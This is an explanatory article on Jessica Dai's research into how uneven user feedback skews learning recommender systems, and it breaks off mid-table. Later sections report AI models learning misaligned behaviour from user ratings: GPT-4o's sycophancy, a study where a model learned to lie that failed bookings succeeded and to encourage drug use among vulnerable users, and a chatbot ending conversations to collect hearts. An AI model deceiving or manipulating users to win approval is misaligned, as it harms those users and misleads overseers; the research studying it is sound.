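# Jessica Dai's research on user feedback and unintended harm in learning systems

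## Background: engagement, user welfare and learning from reactions

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos, songs or products each person sees on an online platform. Most of them learn from engagement, meaning observable reactions such as clicks, likes, comments and shares. Critics have linked these systems to unintended harms, and the common explanation is that platforms pursue engagement or profit while their users want something else. In *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?*, Dai, Flanigan and colleagues (2024) asked whether recommendations could still harm users if a platform wanted exactly what is good for them. They proved that such a platform can still skew what people see, because some content draws reactions more often than other content.

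Jessica Dai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the paper with Bailey Flanigan, Nika Haghtalab, Meena Jagadeesan and Chara Podimata. The five names are listed alphabetically, and the results are joint work. Dai's later work with others examines how far comparisons between answers can guide the training of language models, in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025). It also examines how to detect harm using user reports (2025) and social media posts, the latter in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), by Dai, Garcia and colleagues.

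### The usual account of harm

User welfare is how good an item is for the person who sees it, whether or not that person reacts. The simplest reason for a platform to neglect it is that advertising revenue grows with time spent on the platform. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue that removing the profit motive would not solve the problem. The platform in their model aims only at user welfare, but it observes only behavior and assumes that people do what they want to do. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, although the guest who emptied it was hoping somebody would take it away.

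The model splits each user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and it treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. A session on the platform has two phases. In the first, system 2 gains an average value v from each item, gives up W (the value of doing something else), and wants to continue after each item with probability q. Once system 2 has had enough, system 1 may keep the user scrolling. Each item hooks it with probability p, and every extra item costs the user W and gives nothing back. The expected welfare from a visit is therefore

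(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and the expected session length is 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p). If the expected welfare is negative, the user stays away altogether.

A made-up example shows how engagement can mislead. Let W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8. With p = 0.5, the user sees six items on average and gains 1.5. If the platform switches to more compulsive content, so that p = 0.7, the session grows to about 7.3 items but the gain drops below 0.2. At p = 0.75 the gain is negative and the user quits. Content that holds system 2's interest for longer (q of about 0.84, with p back at 0.5) would also produce a session of 7.3 items, but the user would gain about 2.2. The platform therefore cannot tell from session length alone whether its content has become more compulsive or holds system 2's interest for longer.

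This stylized model establishes only that engagement and welfare can diverge. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for such a divergence on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of posts for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The chronological set controlled for users' own choices about whom to follow. A browser extension hid the feed while it gathered the posts. Participants then rated the posts in random order, including on whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

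Compared with that control, the engagement ranking selected posts that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (0.24). Readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards (0.17). When asked what they wanted, users rated the engagement-ranked posts slightly higher overall (0.06) but the political ones among them lower (0.18). By this measure, engagement was some guide to what people valued, but it clearly failed on political posts.

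Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty posts by stated preference. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The result suggests that asking people what they want may not be enough to fix the problems with engagement ranking, but twenty posts, half of them already picked for engagement, is a narrow test. The study also covered only a single point in time. A 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and co-authors found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on users' feelings about political opponents over periods of up to three months.

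Newer evidence suggests that some kinds of reaction reflect users' values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (an average rank correlation of 0.30), but the values that the algorithm amplified were negatively correlated with theirs (−0.15). Users tended to like and repost posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, which suggests that people often reply in order to object. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of reactions, but X's ranking formula has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted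 like. Epstein and colleagues propose that when people object to posts, the algorithm therefore shows them more posts they object to. They have not tested this causally, and their data on individual reactions come from only 149 people.

A harm can also go undetected in users' reactions. In a field study reported by Northwestern University (2026), an engagement-based feed led users to see their own network as more hostile to political opponents but did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. A platform tracking only those behaviors would have missed the effect.

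Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, call the general problem reward misspecification, which means training a system on a measure that differs from what its designers or users want. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) open *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* with the example of recommenders, which engineers optimize for clicks or watch time because well-being is hard to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the problem more precisely, saying that a reward is misspecified when it fails to rank possible outcomes in the same order as the true objective. By that test, a feed could safely be trained on clicks only if better posts always drew more clicks than worse ones.

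The damage from a wrong measure depends partly on how hard the system optimizes it. In one simulation by Pan and colleagues, an AI system controlled a car joining a highway. The true goal was to shorten commutes, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller models merged the car into traffic, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the highway fast but left the car's passengers stuck. The true objective suffered under five of the nine misspecified rewards tested across four simulated settings, so a wrong measure does not always lead to a bad outcome.

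The altruistic platform described by Kleinberg and colleagues also belongs under this heading, because it still optimizes session length as if that were welfare. Whether a platform is greedy or naive, the natural remedy is a better measure of what is good for users.

A second account of harm is that recommendations change what users want. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) showed in simulations that a recommender trained for long-run engagement can push people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. They noted that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice.

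### Learning what is good by showing it

Even a platform with the right objective has to learn which items serve that objective. Dai and colleagues describe this process with a standard model of repeated choice called the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each round, a learner picks one option, or "arm", and learns only about that option. Here each arm is a piece of content, and pulling it means showing it to the user. Each time an item is shown, it produces a loss, a number that is higher the worse the item is for the user.

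A platform that always shows the item with the lowest average loss so far can settle on the wrong one. Suppose a feed has a recipe, a news explainer and a political quarrel, whose average losses for a certain user are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The platform does not know these averages, and the loss varies from one showing to the next. It tries each item once. The user happens to be in a hurry when the recipe appears, so the recipe's loss is 0.6, while the explainer's is 0.3 and the quarrel's is 0.5. The platform then picks the explainer. With more showings, the explainer's average rises to 0.4, but this is still lower than the recipe's single loss of 0.6, so the platform never shows the recipe again. More data on the explainer cannot correct the mistake, because the platform needs more data on the recipe.

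The cure is exploration, which means showing items that look inferior in order to learn more about them. Exploration has a price, since some of those items really are inferior. Regret measures the total cost of not having known the best item from the start:

regret = (expected total loss of the items shown) − (expected total loss of the best single item).

Over 1,000 rounds, a platform that showed only the recipe would lose 200. The platform stuck on the explainer loses about 400, so its regret is about 200 and keeps growing by 0.2 a round. Suppose another platform explores, showing the recipe 850 times, the explainer 100 times and the quarrel 50 times. Its loss is 170 + 40 + 25 = 235, so its regret is 35, or 0.035 per round. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero over time. The name is slightly misleading, because total regret may keep rising, though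 more and more slowly.

In this example, each item's losses vary around a fixed average. The 2024 paper also treats a harder case, in which the losses can follow any sequence set before the first round. Tastes that change over months would fit this case.

Two features of the model matter for the question about well-meaning platforms. First, the loss stands for user welfare itself, so a learner that minimizes regret is trying to do what is best for the user, and the model rules out reward misspecification by assumption. Second, the learner doesn't always observe a loss when it shows an item, as it would in a textbook bandit. Real users often scroll past without reacting, and the platform learns nothing. Dai and colleagues therefore give each item a feedback rate f, the probability that showing the item produces a reaction the learner can observe. On average, the platform must show an item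 twice to get one observable reaction when f = 0.5, and ten times when f = 0.1.

An item's feedback rate is separate from how good it is. People share controversial posts they agree with and argue under ones they dislike, while a useful educational video may draw no response. In this model, a reaction provides information about welfare but has no value of its own.

### Own-group content on Facebook

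Differences in feedback rates matter mainly when they are related to something people care about. The 2024 paper takes its first example of a troubling relation from *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023), which examines whether algorithms over-represent content from a user's own social group. Drawing on psychology, the study hypothesizes that an algorithm that learns from snap decisions will be more biased, because people show more bias in snap decisions than in slow ones.

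The first test was a laboratory task with 981 online participants. Each chose four films from a set of 42, and each film was recommended by a stranger whose name signaled race and gender. The experimenters assigned the names at random, so film quality could not explain a preference for certain names. Some participants had fifteen minutes and a calm timer, while others had five minutes and a timer that rapidly counted milliseconds. Participants with more time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if a member of their own group recommended it. Among rushed participants, the gap was 3.1 points, on a base rate of about 18 percent.

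Agan and colleagues then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The algorithm trained on rushed choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 slots higher than the rest, compared with about one slot for the other. In a repeat with 753 white men, the gaps were 3.3 slots for rushed choices and 1.9 for unhurried ones, although the men's own choices had shown no significant group preference in either condition. They suggest that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes noise and allows a faint tendency to determine the ranking. The repeat is therefore good evidence that algorithms can magnify small biases, but weaker evidence that haste creates them.

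The second test was an audit of Facebook. In video interviews, 662 American users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person among the first 60 items in their News Feed. Interviewers noted the apparent race of each poster. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked those from the user's own racial group 1.19 slots higher. Facebook's friend-suggestion tool, People You May Know, showed no detectable bias among the 436 participants whose suggestions the team recorded. A separate survey confirmed that people choose friends more deliberately than they react to posts. Among 200 users in India, with religion in place of race, the News Feed gap was 1.11 slots, and the friend suggestions again showed no detectable bias. The News Feed gap is well established in these samples, but as Agan and colleagues acknowledge, the audit only suggests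 that quick decisions are the cause, because the two tools differ in many other ways.

The result may not hold for every kind of group. Milli and colleagues found the reverse for political sides on Twitter, where ranking by stated preference showed people more content from their own side than ranking by engagement did. Perhaps people favor their own party as a considered choice, but not their own race.

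For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded recent reactions. Own-group posts made up 44.7 percent of the ten posts these users most wanted to see, 50.5 percent of the first ten that News Feed showed them, and 59.9 percent of the last ten they had reacted to. If those first ten are a fair sample of what people see, own-group posts drew reactions at nearly one and a half times the rate of other posts.

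Agan and colleagues interpret this in the usual way, as behavior misrepresenting preference. In their account, Facebook trains on hasty reactions and wrongly treats them as considered wishes. Dai and colleagues consider a different implication, which holds even if the platform doesn't count a reaction as a sign of quality. Posts that people react to more readily have a higher feedback rate, so the platform learns about them faster. If its learning algorithm responded by showing such posts more often, users would see disproportionately many posts from their own group, risking echo chambers and polarization even though the platform's objective was correct.

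## 2024: a platform that wants what its users want can still skew what they see

Dai and colleagues proved that a learning algorithm's response to an item's feedback rate depends on how the algorithm handles showings that draw no reaction. They constructed several no-regret algorithms, all of which serve the user nearly as well as always showing the best single item would. When an item's feedback rate rises, one algorithm shows the item more often, another less often, and a third about as often as before.

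### The model and its two counts

In the model, a platform serves one user for T rounds, choosing from K items. The user incurs an item's loss every time it is shown, but the platform observes that loss only with probability f. Each item's f is fixed, and the platform does not know it at the start.

Two counts describe how the platform treats an item. The arm pull count (APC) is the expected number of times the platform shows the item over the T rounds. The feedback observation count (FOC) is the expected number of times it shows the item and observes a reaction. Whether the user reacts to a given showing does not depend on anything that happened in earlier rounds, so

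FOC = f × APC.

An item with f = 0.3 that appears 1,000 times draws 300 reactions on average.

Dai and colleagues give an example of a harm for each count. For APC, which measures exposure, the example is the surplus of own-group posts described earlier. For FOC, which measures visible engagement, it is incendiary content, which attracts many retweets. If FOC rises with f, people who want retweets have a reason to write more incendiary posts. Other users also see the retweets, so the effect can reach people to whom the platform never recommended the post. Neither harm is part of the loss, which covers only how much one user likes one item.

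The theorems describe how these counts change when one item's feedback rate f rises and everything else, including the item's quality, stays the same. An algorithm has positive feedback monotonicity in APC if the item's APC never falls as f rises, and negative feedback monotonicity if it never rises. If APC does not change, the algorithm is balanced. The same definitions apply to FOC. These properties are demanding because they must hold for every item, every pair of feedback rates and every possible set of losses. Each comparison is between an item and itself at a different feedback rate, so a difference in quality between reactive and quiet items cannot produce the effect.

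### Reactions to the best item always rise

No-regret algorithms cannot produce every combination of these properties. In particular, FOC cannot stay level or fall for every item as its feedback rate rises. If an item is clearly the best one for the user, a no-regret algorithm must show it in almost every round, whatever its feedback rate, because showing anything worse adds to the regret. The number of showings therefore stays near T, and the number of reactions grows with f. Over a million rounds, raising the best item's feedback rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increases its reactions from nearly 200,000 to nearly 800,000.

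The same reasoning limits how far APC can be skewed. If an item is worse than the best one by a fixed amount, each showing adds that amount to the regret, so the item's share of all showings must shrink towards zero. Any skew in exposure is therefore largest while the platform is still learning, or among items that are about equally good. Neither case is rare on a real platform, where new posts arrive constantly and many are close in quality.

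### Three ways of handling silence

Dai and colleagues show that a standard bandit algorithm fails on a real feed if it simply counts silence as zero value. In their example, one item is worth 1 to the user, with f = 1/4, and another is worth 1/2, with f = 1. The better item then appears to be worth only 1/4, while the other still appears to be worth 1/2. EXP3, a standard algorithm that picks items at random and gradually favors those that seem better, therefore settles on the worse item and loses half a unit in almost every round. Reactive content wins here only because the platform wrongly treats silence as dislike, and an algorithm that does this is not a no-regret algorithm.

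The paper's three constructions avoid the mistake. Each places a layer between the user and an ordinary no-regret algorithm, called the base algorithm. The base algorithm picks an item, the layer shows that item for a block of consecutive rounds, and the base algorithm then receives a single loss, as if it had shown the item once. It never receives information about f. The constructions differ mainly in block length. In the regret bounds below, R(T) is the base algorithm's regret over T rounds when it observes every loss.

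BB_Divide gives every block the same length, 3 ln T / f\*, rounded up. The designer chooses f\* to be no larger than the lowest feedback rate of any item. The chance that a block of this length passes without a reaction is at most 1/T³. If a block draws several reactions, BB_Divide passes one at random to the base algorithm and discards the rest. Regret is at most (3 ln T / f\*) · R(T f\* / (3 ln T)), because the base algorithm makes fewer decisions and each one lasts longer. Since the feedback rate f does not affect block length, APC stays level to within 1/T of a showing, and FOC rises with f.

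BB_Pull shows the chosen item until the user reacts. This takes 1/f rounds on average, where f is the item's feedback rate, so items with lower rates need longer blocks. Regret is at most R(T) divided by the lowest feedback rate. Raising an item's f never increases its APC or decreases its FOC.

BB_DA uses longer blocks for items with higher feedback rates (f). Each block's length is (1 + f) · 3 ln T / f\*, rounded up, and regret is at most (6 ln T / f\*) · R(T f\* / (3 ln T)). FOC rises with f, and APC rises or stays level, again to within 1/T. The designer must know every item's f in advance to set the block lengths.

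The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that T = 1,000,000, that f\* and the platform's lowest feedback rate are both 0.2, and that the base algorithm picks one poor item ten times before dropping it permanently. The item's feedback rate then rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The last column assumes that the base algorithm's regret grows with the square root of T, as EXP3's does.

| Method | Block length | Expected showings (APC) | Expected reactions (FOC) | Regret bound, relative to the base algorithm |
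|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB_Divide | 208 at both rates | 2,080 at both rates | 416, rising to 1,664 | about 14 times |
| BB_Pull | 5 on average, falling to 1.25 | 50, falling to 12.5 | 10 at both rates | 5 times |
| BB_DA | 249, rising to 374 | 2,490, rising to 3,740 | 498, rising to 2,992 | about 29 times |

BB_Pull shows the poor item far less than the other two methods at either feedback rate, because it stops as soon as it receives feedback. It also has the largest relative skew, a fourfold drop in showings. BB_DA can at most roughly double an item's showings within a block, since 1 + f lies between 1 and 2. In this example, it adds 1,250 showings of the poor item, or about one every 800 rounds.

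The skew can be much larger between items of equal quality. Suppose two items are equally good for the user, one with f = 0.2 and one with f = 0.8, and the base algorithm keeps alternating between them. The item with f = 0.2 then gets 80 percent of the showings under BB_Pull, 50 percent under BB_Divide and 40 percent under BB_DA. Regret is zero in all three cases because the user is equally well off with either item. A platform that judged its algorithm by regret alone could not distinguish these three feeds, even if one item were a political argument and the other a geometry lesson.

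### Why the proofs work

Two runs of the same algorithm can differ by chance, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one feedback rate. Dai and colleagues handle this with a technique called coupling. They imagine two copies of the platform that differ only in one item's feedback rate, and give both copies the same random outcomes wherever the probabilities allow it. The base algorithm receives losses but no information about feedback rates, so it can receive the same losses and make the same random choices in both copies. It then picks the same items in the same order, and the copies can differ only in how long that one item's blocks last.

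Under BB_Pull, a higher feedback rate means a shorter wait for a reaction, and the coupling ensures that no block of the item is longer in the high-rate copy than in the low-rate copy. By round T, the high-rate copy has therefore completed at least as many picks in the sequence, so the item has drawn at least as many reactions.

Suppose the high-rate copy reaches a certain point in the sequence 40 rounds before the other copy. It saved all 40 rounds through shorter blocks of the item in question, so it has shown that item 40 fewer times up to that point. Even if it then spent all 40 rounds showing the item, it would only match the other copy's count. The number of showings (APC) therefore cannot rise.

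The same argument gives the opposite result for BB_DA, because the item's blocks get longer as f rises. In BB_Divide, the blocks are equally long in both copies, so the item is shown equally often in both. Both methods have a small chance that some block passes without a reaction, so their guarantees include a margin of 1/T.

These general results leave open whether APC actually changes with f. The paper answers this for one base algorithm, active arm elimination, which drops an item once there is enough evidence that another is better. With this algorithm and enough rounds, raising the f of any item except the best makes BB_Pull show that item strictly less and BB_DA show it strictly more. Under BB_Pull, the number of reactions stays constant to within 1/T, as in the table above.

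### A better regret bound with less predictable effects

The guarantees for BB_Pull and BB_DA require each item's losses to vary around a fixed average. BB_Divide also works when losses follow an arbitrary sequence set in advance, but a single item that rarely gets feedback can make it very slow. If one item had a feedback rate of 0.001, every block for every item would have to last more than 41,000 of the million rounds.

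Dai and colleagues therefore designed another algorithm for this harder case, called 3-Phase EXP3. It first shows each item until it has drawn a set number of reactions, which gives a reliable estimate of 1/f. It then shows each item until one more reaction comes, for a separate estimate that is correct on average. In the third phase it runs EXP3, scaling up each observed loss by the second estimate to make up for the silences. Its regret is at most proportional to

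√(T · ln K · Σ 1/f),

where the sum runs over all items. The bound for EXP3 under BB_Divide has K divided by the lowest f in place of the sum, and an additional factor of ln T under the root.

The paper puts the improvement at up to a factor of K, but its formulas give at most √K, ignoring the logarithm. The sum is never smaller than 1 divided by the lowest f, and both the sum and the quantity it replaces are under a square root. With 100 items, one with f = 0.001 and the rest with f = 1, the sum is 1,099 and the quantity it replaces is 100,000, so the bound shrinks by a factor of about 9.5.

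The drawback is that the algorithm's effect on exposure has no consistent direction. In a test with two items and 1,000 rounds, APC fell as f rose when the items' losses were 0.9 and 0.1, but rose when the losses were swapped. The test used a simplified version that received the feedback rates instead of estimating them. Dai and colleagues suggest that the direction varies because the algorithm builds f into its loss estimates, so how it handles missing feedback affects which items it picks. A platform using such an algorithm could not predict the skew from the algorithm alone.

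### Reactive items in simulation

The paper also reports simulations of BB_Pull with active arm elimination, BB_Pull with UCB (which picks the item whose quality could plausibly be highest, given the data), and the simplified 3-Phase EXP3. Dai and colleagues generated 100 random instances, each with 100 items and 1,000 rounds. They drew each item's average quality and feedback rate separately, so items with high feedback rates were on average no better or worse than items with low rates.

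The correlation between f and APC averaged −0.33 across the instances for both versions of BB_Pull and −0.23 for 3-Phase EXP3, so the platform showed reactive items somewhat less than quiet ones. The correlation between f and FOC was positive in every instance, averaging 0.43 for BB_Pull with UCB, 0.72 for 3-Phase EXP3 and 0.74 for BB_Pull with active arm elimination.

Neither result is very surprising. Two of the three algorithms use BB_Pull, which the theorems had already shown to favor items with low feedback rates, and the simulations did not include BB_DA. The positive correlation with FOC is partly arithmetic, since FOC is f times APC. With only ten rounds per item on average, the simulations also cover only an early stage of learning. Still, in the incendiary-content example, the two correlations together suggest that a platform can show provocative posts less often than others and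 still collect more reactions on them. People who write for reactions may therefore be rewarded even when the algorithm shows their posts less.

### Which skew would be better

Dai and colleagues do not recommend one direction for all content. A platform may want reactions to rise with f for posts that start constructive discussions, but prefer balance or a negative effect for own-group content. The paper's algorithms treat all content alike, so they cannot make this distinction. Doing so would require finer control over different kinds of content, which the paper leaves to future work.

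Showing items with low feedback rates more often can also cause harm. The full version of the paper considers a government that uses a bandit algorithm to choose which businesses to audit. An audit of a small firm without an accounting department may often fail to establish whether the firm broke the law, so such firms have low feedback rates. If the government used BB_Pull, it would audit each of them repeatedly until it got an answer.

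Achieving this balance also wastes information. In the illustration above, BB_Divide collects about 166 reactions in each block when f = 0.8 but passes on only one. Platforms already struggle to learn from people who seldom react. Dai and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could use more of the data while keeping some control over the skew.

### From the model to real platforms

The theorems do not establish that real platforms show too much provocative content. Of the three constructions, only BB_DA reliably increases how often such content is shown, and a platform is unlikely to choose it because it requires knowing every feedback rate in advance and gives more showings to items that need fewer to produce a reaction. BB_Pull is the more natural rule and has the opposite effect. The own-group skew on Facebook may therefore be unrelated to this mechanism, since a platform that optimizes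 for engagement would produce it too.

The model also leaves out much of what people worry about in recommender systems. It has one user, whose tastes do not respond to the feed, and a fixed set of items whose creators do not respond to incentives. The only feedback loop is between the learner and its own data. The fear that writers will produce more incendiary posts is therefore an interpretation of the FOC result, not something the paper proves. A 2023 model by Buening and co-authors lets creators choose their feedback rates strategically, but its platform may value clicks as well as quality.

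Treating feedback rates as fixed is also a simplification. Eye-tracking research that Dai and colleagues cite found that clicks depend on an item's position and on what else is on the page, so the way a platform arranges its feed changes feedback rates. Dai and colleagues also assume that a reaction reveals the item's true loss, and that the chance of a reaction does not depend on how the user felt about that showing.

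A related result suggests that feedback rates are only one source of unintended skew. In *Risk preferences of learning algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2024) studied ε-Greedy, a widely used algorithm that mostly picks the option with the best average so far and occasionally tries another at random. Under a wide range of conditions, when options have the same expected payoff, the algorithm ends up choosing the one with less variable payoffs almost all the time. In a later version, they point out that this could favor a platform's own brand, or established sellers, if the platform can measure their value more accurately. Nobody designed the skew in either case, but it comes from noise in the feedback in this model and from missing feedback in the model of Dai and colleagues.

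Feedback loops do not always amplify whatever draws reactions. The theorem on BB_Pull gives a counterexample, in which the loop shows reactive items less often. More recent work on real platforms often assumes that amplification occurs. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), a conceptual paper, describes feedback loops as rich-get-richer processes in which small initial differences grow.

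The field study in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) documents a loop between exposure and learning on a major short-video platform. The platform ran a campaign of sleep reminders to reduce late-night use, but both late-night and overall use rose and stayed higher. According to the study, the campaign temporarily changed which videos people saw, and their responses gave the recommender new evidence that it used to match videos to users better. The study measured engagement and leaves open whether users were better off. It also does not directly test the theorems, which would require changing how readily people react to an item, keeping its quality the same, and tracking how often the platform shows it.

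## 2025: what user ratings leave out, and how this differs from a wrong reward

The 2024 theorems assume that the chance of a user reacting to an item does not depend on how the user felt about it on that occasion. This may well be false for real users. If pleased users react more often than displeased ones, uneven feedback changes both what the system shows and what it learns to pursue. Dai and colleagues wrote about recommenders and did not discuss language models, so the comparison with chatbots below is not theirs.

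Feedback can fail in three ways that are easy to confuse. The reward can be wrong, as when a platform treats session length as if it were user welfare, and more data then only makes the system better at pursuing the wrong goal. The reward can also be right but unevenly observed, as in the 2024 paper, where every reaction is accurate but some items draw more reactions than others. Finally, feedback can record which option is better but not by how much, as when a rater correctly picks the better of two answers without indicating whether the gap is trivial or enormous.

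### When silence depends on how people felt

Suppose an item is worth +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so its true average is 0. Users react with probability 0.8 when pleased and 0.2 when not. In 1,000 showings, the 500 that please the user draw 400 reactions, and the other 500 draw 100. The average of the observed reactions is (400 − 100)/500 = 0.6.

None of the 2024 algorithms corrects this. BB_Pull would show the item until somebody reacted and pass on a value of 0.6 on average. The learner would then rank it above an item reliably worth 0.3, although that item is better, so uneven observation would have turned into reward misspecification.

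The platform could not detect the error from its own records. Suppose instead that 800 of the 1,000 showings had pleased the user and everyone had reacted with probability 0.5. The platform would have recorded the same 400 positive reactions, 100 negative ones and 500 silences, but the true average would have been 0.6. To tell the two situations apart, it would need outside information, such as a survey of people who did not react.

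Without such information, researchers must make assumptions about who reacts. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) addresses chatbot ratings, which often cover less than a few percent of conversations, and assumes the opposite bias, with dissatisfied users more likely to rate. To correct for topics that attract unusually many ratings, its method groups conversations by topic and weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings. Within a topic, however, the method assumes that whether a user rates an answer doesn't depend on the answer's quality. If all 1,000 showings in the example concerned one topic, the estimate would still be 0.6.

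Reactions can also depend on other people's reactions. Tang and Ho (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback*, studied users who see an item's earlier ratings before adding their own. If only the average rating sways them, a no-regret algorithm is still possible under mild conditions. It becomes impossible if a longer record sways them more, so that the chance of a positive rating is

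(wθ + nρ)/(w + n),

where θ is the item's quality, ρ is the positive share of its n earlier ratings, and w is the weight users give their own experience. As n grows, each new user adds less independent information, and the average settles at a value that depends partly on the luck of the first few ratings. Even infinitely many ratings would not reveal the item's quality. Tang and Ho suggest hiding the earlier ratings from a small share of users.

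### Chatbots trained on thumbs and hearts

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The rollout finished on April 25, and the company began reversing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

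OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. This early assessment did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

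Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because its other evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly repeated the measure used in training.

Either a wrong reward or selective reactions could explain the episode. If people approve of flattery, ratings would reward it even if every user gave them. If pleased users are also more likely to rate answers, the ratings exaggerate how many people approve. OpenAI did not report how users who rated answers differed from those who did not, so we cannot distinguish the two explanations in this case.

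Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already tested how badly training on user ratings could go wrong. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by language models. The conversations covered therapy-style talk, bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that users could not see. The simulated users tended to rate honest reports of the error badly, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

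In the therapy setting, the researchers varied the share of users who would reward the model for encouraging harmful behavior, such as drug use. Even when only 2 percent would do so, the model learned to recognize them from cues in the conversation and encouraged their harmful behavior, while treating everyone else normally. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

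The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped more, but in the booking setting it led the model to stop lying and start talking users out of their trips.

These results show what such training can produce, but not how often it happens with real users. The researchers also wrote signs of gullibility into the vulnerable users' profiles, though they report that the results held without those signs. The reward is wrong here because the simulated users approve of answers that harm them or that they cannot check.

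Less dramatic evidence from real users shows how missing feedback can distort a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot partly on heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users gave to about 0.1 percent of messages. They built a reward model, a program that scores answers, to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. They labeled every answer without a heart as 0, even if everybody valued it. The reward model sometimes penalized justified refusals for this reason. The 2024 paper's EXP3 example involved the same mistake of treating missing feedback as zero value.

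In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the most heavily optimized chatbot received 28 percent more hearts, or roughly 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Its helpfulness score from a separate reward model dropped by 16 percent. Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation, and the chatbot began to end conversations itself. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. A less heavily optimized version received 9.7 percent more hearts and scored 4 percent lower on helpfulness.

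A lack of feedback also means different things in different conversations. For example, according to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), people who ask factual questions often copy answers they like, while people in open-ended chats rarely copy anything, even when they are satisfied.

In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Nie, Guan and colleagues found similar problems with user ratings of Meta's social chat characters. Users often left early clarifying questions unrated and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so a reward model trained on thumbs favored long answers over asking what the user meant. Thumbs-ups also clustered at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The team concluded that such models were unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only to help select training examples. Its stated goal was higher engagement, so it had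 reason to distrust the ratings even apart from user welfare.

Developers can avoid the problem of silence by paying people to compare answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the better of two answers, developers fit a reward model to those choices, and they then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. A bias in the choices still carries through. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed that when a user holds a false belief, light training changes the share of answers that endorse it by about

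β · p(1 − p) · (r₁ − r₀),

where p is the share before training, r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards for endorsing and correcting the belief, and β measures how hard the training pushes. A model that almost never endorses the belief to begin with (p near 0) will therefore change little.

They then wrote prompts that each contained a user's mistake. For each prompt, publicly available reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they had a language model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT's users do, but did not test this.

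### Knowing which answer is better, but not by how much

Even unbiased comparisons have a limit. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Eric Zhao, Jessica Dai and Pranjal Awasthi assume that comparisons are unlimited, free of error and available on demand. Post-training is the stage after a language model has learned from large amounts of text, when developers shape how it answers. The paper treats the model as a set of m existing strategies, and post-training as choosing which one to apply to each query. Because the model cannot tell all queries apart, it must treat many of them alike.

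This resembles an election in which each query is a voter, each strategy is a candidate, and each ballot ranks the strategies by how well they would answer that query. Because the voters are queries rather than people, the problem arises even if all human raters agree. Earlier research showed that standard RLHF is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which a candidate earns one point for every rival it beats on each ballot.

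Suppose a model has three strategies and must use the same one for three queries:

| Strategy | Utility on query 1 | Utility on query 2 | Utility on query 3 | Total utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
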